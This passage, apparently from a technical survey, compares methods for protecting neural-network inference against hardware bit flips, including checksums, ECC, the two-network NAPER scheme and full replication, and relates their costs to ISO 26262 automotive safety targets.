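Before deployment, the software times both on every layer and keeps the faster one. Compared with using whole-layer checksums everywhere, this cut the slowdown from 17 to 4.6 per cent for a small video-analysis network and from 5.3 to 3.5 per cent for the much larger Wide-ResNet-50.

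The thread checksums miss flipped weights because each thread, to avoid extra loading, computes the weight sums from the weights it has just read. The whole-layer version can catch them because it uses sums stored in advance. An engineer relying on checksums to protect memory would have to use the slower whole-layer version everywhere or keep ECC on, as Kosaian and Rashmi assume.

Microcontrollers, the tiny processors in drones and sensors, run one thread and have no idle multipliers to do the extra work. In 2023, Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues tested protection methods by flipping bits in the registers of a simulated processor (*Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*). Duplicating every instruction made one type of convolutional layer execute 152 per cent more instructions, rather than 100 per cent more, because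 the program also has to compare the results. Using checksums, and duplicating only the small steps after each multiplication, added 56 to 61 per cent.

The saving was much larger in a network made of fully connected layers. The usual checksum method tests both the rows and the columns of a product, but with a single input vector the row test repeats the whole multiplication. A network protected this way executed 135.8 per cent more instructions. Keeping only the column test, with weight sums computed in advance, reduced the increase to 10.5 per cent. Both versions cut silent errors from about 35 per cent of trials to 0.2 per cent.

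### Two different networks instead of three copies

On a small device with a deadline, triplication forces the designer to choose a smaller, less accurate network, because three copies must finish in the time that one would take. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) instead uses two separately trained networks of the same design and averages their answers, which makes the pair more accurate than either alone. In place of a third copy, the device stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights.

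If a weight is 3 in one network and 10 in the other, the stored sum is 13. If a bit flip turns the 3 into 67, the weights no longer add up to 13, and the device uses a checksum for each network to find the damaged one. It then answers with the undamaged network and repairs the weight between inputs by computing 13 − 10 = 3. With floating-point weights, the stored sum can be rounded, so subtraction may not restore every bit. Storing the bitwise XOR of the two weights would avoid this.

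On a Jetson Nano, a cheap computer with 4 GB of memory, NAPER added 201 per cent to memory use, about the same as triplication, but answered about 40 per cent faster than triplication. With a deadline of 200 milliseconds, an unprotected network scored nearly 75 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while triplication scored about 67 per cent and NAPER about 74. Part of NAPER's gain over triplication comes from having two networks vote, which would help even without faults.

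Rajagede and colleagues also tested checksums with a reload from disk. This method increased memory use by only 1.6 to 1.8 per cent, but some reloads took too long, so the device missed deadlines. NAPER met every deadline in a simulated camera feed of four frames a second, though it lost some accuracy while one network was out of use.

The repair works only if damage in each layer is confined to one of the three stored sets, which are the two networks and the sums. At the highest error rate tested, a BER of 10^−5, even ResNet20, the smallest network, would often fail this condition. It has about 8.6 million weight bits, so each set would have about 86 flips spread over 20 layers, and most layers would have damage in at least two sets. The tests therefore probably damaged one set at a time. Triplication with a vote on each weight would easily survive this rate, so NAPER gives up some protection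 against heavy damage in return for speed and accuracy.

### The methods side by side

The table gives the costs reported for each method. A dash stands for a cost without a usable figure.

| Method | Memory added | Time added | Errors covered | Setting of the cost figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED, 64-bit words | 12.5% | up to 10% | one flip per word | time from a workstation GPU |
| SECDED and zeroing, Raji and colleagues | 37.5% | — | one or two flips per weight | digit classifier |
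| RangeGuard, Ko and colleagues | none beyond existing check bits | 0.008% | large changes in value | simulated GPU |
| In-place SECDED, Guan and colleagues | none | — | one flip per word | retrained int8 classifiers |
| In-place two-flip code, Lee and Yang | none | — | two flips per word | int8 classifiers |
| MSET | none | — | top exponent bit | small vision transformers |
| *SANAI*'s detector | none | none; 0.41% chip area | single flips, detection only | simulated 8 × 8 multiplier array |
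| Codes on half the bit planes, Xie and colleagues | — | 13% | flips in the protected planes | simulated HBM, language model |
| Spare copies of 1% of weights, Schmedding and colleagues | about 25% | 1.4% | flips in the copied weights | ResNet50 |
| Column checksums, Altenbernd and colleagues | under 0.1% | 6–13% | arithmetic; weights if sums are stored | language models on GPUs |
| Norm bounds, Altenbernd and colleagues | almost none | under 5% | large floating-point errors | language models on GPUs |
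| Convolution checksums, Zhao and colleagues | — | 4–8% | arithmetic; weights by reloading | classifiers on CPUs |
| Solving for weights, Ponader and colleagues | 54–102%, on disk | — | one damaged layer between checkpoints | small classifiers |
| *Structural Coding* | 15.7% | 3% | large DRAM faults | image classifiers |
| Zero-sum weights, Lu and colleagues | none | — | a few wrong weights per layer | single layers of small classifiers |
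| *ReaLM* | — | 1.4% chip area | arithmetic at low voltage | simulated chip |
| Checks chosen by input, Xue and colleagues | — | 2–11% | arithmetic | image networks |
| *LM-Fix*, 200-token test | 2–5% | 1–8% | 91–99.8% of single weight flips | language models |
| Range limits | almost none | 0.3–7.5% estimated, up to 11.4% measured | values outside the normal range | operation counts; desktop GPU |
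| Checksum chosen per layer, Kosaian and Rashmi | — | 3.5% and 4.6% in two networks | arithmetic | T4 GPU |
| Microcontroller checksums, Sharif and colleagues | 1.5–5% | 10–25% more instructions | register flips | simulated processor |
| Duplicated feature maps and reruns, Mahmoud and colleagues | — | 1.6% (GPU), 7.7% (CPU), without reruns | 99.78% of harmful activation flips | Jetson Xavier |
| 15% of channels duplicated, Ahmadilivani and colleagues | about 15% | 7–12% beyond range limits | weight flips, partly | desktop GPU |
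| NAPER, Rajagede and colleagues | 201% | about 40% less than triplication | damage to one stored set per layer | Jetson Nano |
| Full duplication | 100% | up to 83% | nearly all, detection only | desktop GPU |
| Full triplication | 200% | 200%, estimated | nearly all, with correction | operation counts |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because some measure extra chip area and others measure extra running time. A buyer of finished GPUs also can't add circuits. Operation counts predict running time poorly. For ResNet50, Mahmoud and colleagues counted 20.8 per cent more multiplications but measured a slowdown of 4.6 per cent, again without the reruns. NAPER's 40 per cent is relative to triplication, while most other rows compare a protected network with an unprotected one.

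The accuracy results for these rows differ just as much. The 15 per cent duplication scheme kept accuracy loss below 4 per cent at a BER of 10^−4 for AlexNet, but only at 10^−5 for VGG-16. Esposito and colleagues tried to remove such differences by testing five software methods on the same five networks. The best range limits cut the share of single weight flips that changed LeNet5's answers from 3.31 to 0.85 per cent, but the gain was much smaller in two larger networks. One method limited the worst accuracy loss in ResNet18 to 13 per cent under single weight flips, but the loss exceeded 35 per cent when groups of activations were corrupted.

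Their comparison also showed that putting a median filter between layers requires retraining, which the table leaves out. The filter adds little computation, but after retraining MnasNet scored 35.4 per cent, down from 83. Triplication needs no retraining and doesn't change the network's normal answers.

### What car safety rules ask for

ISO 26262 ranks a car's functions by how dangerous their failure would be, and its strictest level is ASIL D. Besides limiting failures to 10 per billion hours, ASIL D requires that at least 99 per cent of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware come from faults that are harmless or that a safety mechanism handles before they can cause a dangerous failure on their own. The coverage targets for ASIL C and B are 97 and 90 per cent. A separate target applies to hidden faults, such as a broken voter that nobody notices until the first real error.

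The 2017 estimate for the weight buffers of one small classifier was 63 failures per billion hours. Coverage of 90 per cent would reduce that to 6.3, which is still most of the allowance, and 99 per cent would reduce it to 0.63. The standard also requires the car to reach a safe state in time, so a mechanism that finds a flipped weight an hour later may not count as handling it.

Full duplication can reach 99 per cent fault coverage, but checks with less overhead can also reach it for some parts. In 2021, Goldstein, Ferreira and colleagues, in *A Lightweight Error-Resiliency Mechanism for Deep Neural Networks*, reported over 99 per cent coverage of faults in multiply-and-add circuits with a 5-bit arithmetic code, which they describe as complying with ASIL D. Codes of this kind can work by multiplying numbers by a constant such as 29. Without a fault, sums of these coded numbers and their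 products with ordinary numbers are also multiples of 29. A single flipped bit changes the result by a power of two, so it is no longer a multiple of 29.

Coverage of the multipliers doesn't show how well the whole chip is protected, because the chip also has memory, wiring and control circuits. The measured percentage also depends on which faults are simulated. Mahmoud and colleagues reached 99.78 per cent against single-bit flips, but these made up less than a fifth of the wrong values in the large gate-level GPU simulation described earlier. A safety engineer would need to repeat the test with the errors that the actual chip produces.

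### When full replication is still the right choice

For stored weights alone, keeping a third copy in memory is rarely worthwhile. ECC corrects the common errors, a checksum detects most of the rest, and reloading the weights from a clean file on disk repairs those, however many there are. Replication makes sense where there is no such file, or where the device can't wait for a reload, as on a spacecraft or in a fast control loop. It is also practical for tiny networks, since three copies of ResNet20 take only about 3 MB.

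The case for full replication is stronger for computation than for stored weights. Checksums work on multiplications and sums but not on activation functions and other nonlinear steps, so designers still duplicate those. Checksums on the network's layers also don't protect the program's instructions or the addresses it uses. Running everything on two separate chips covers all of these. It also covers permanent defects, which would corrupt every repeat on the same chip in the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues cite Tesla's self-driving computer as a system that fully duplicates its computation.

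Replicating a few small but critical items takes very little memory. The router of a mixture-of-experts model holds under 0.1 per cent of the weights, so two extra copies add less than 0.2 per cent to the memory. The stored checksums are also worth replicating, because a flip in one of them could make the software alter an undamaged layer while trying to repair it.
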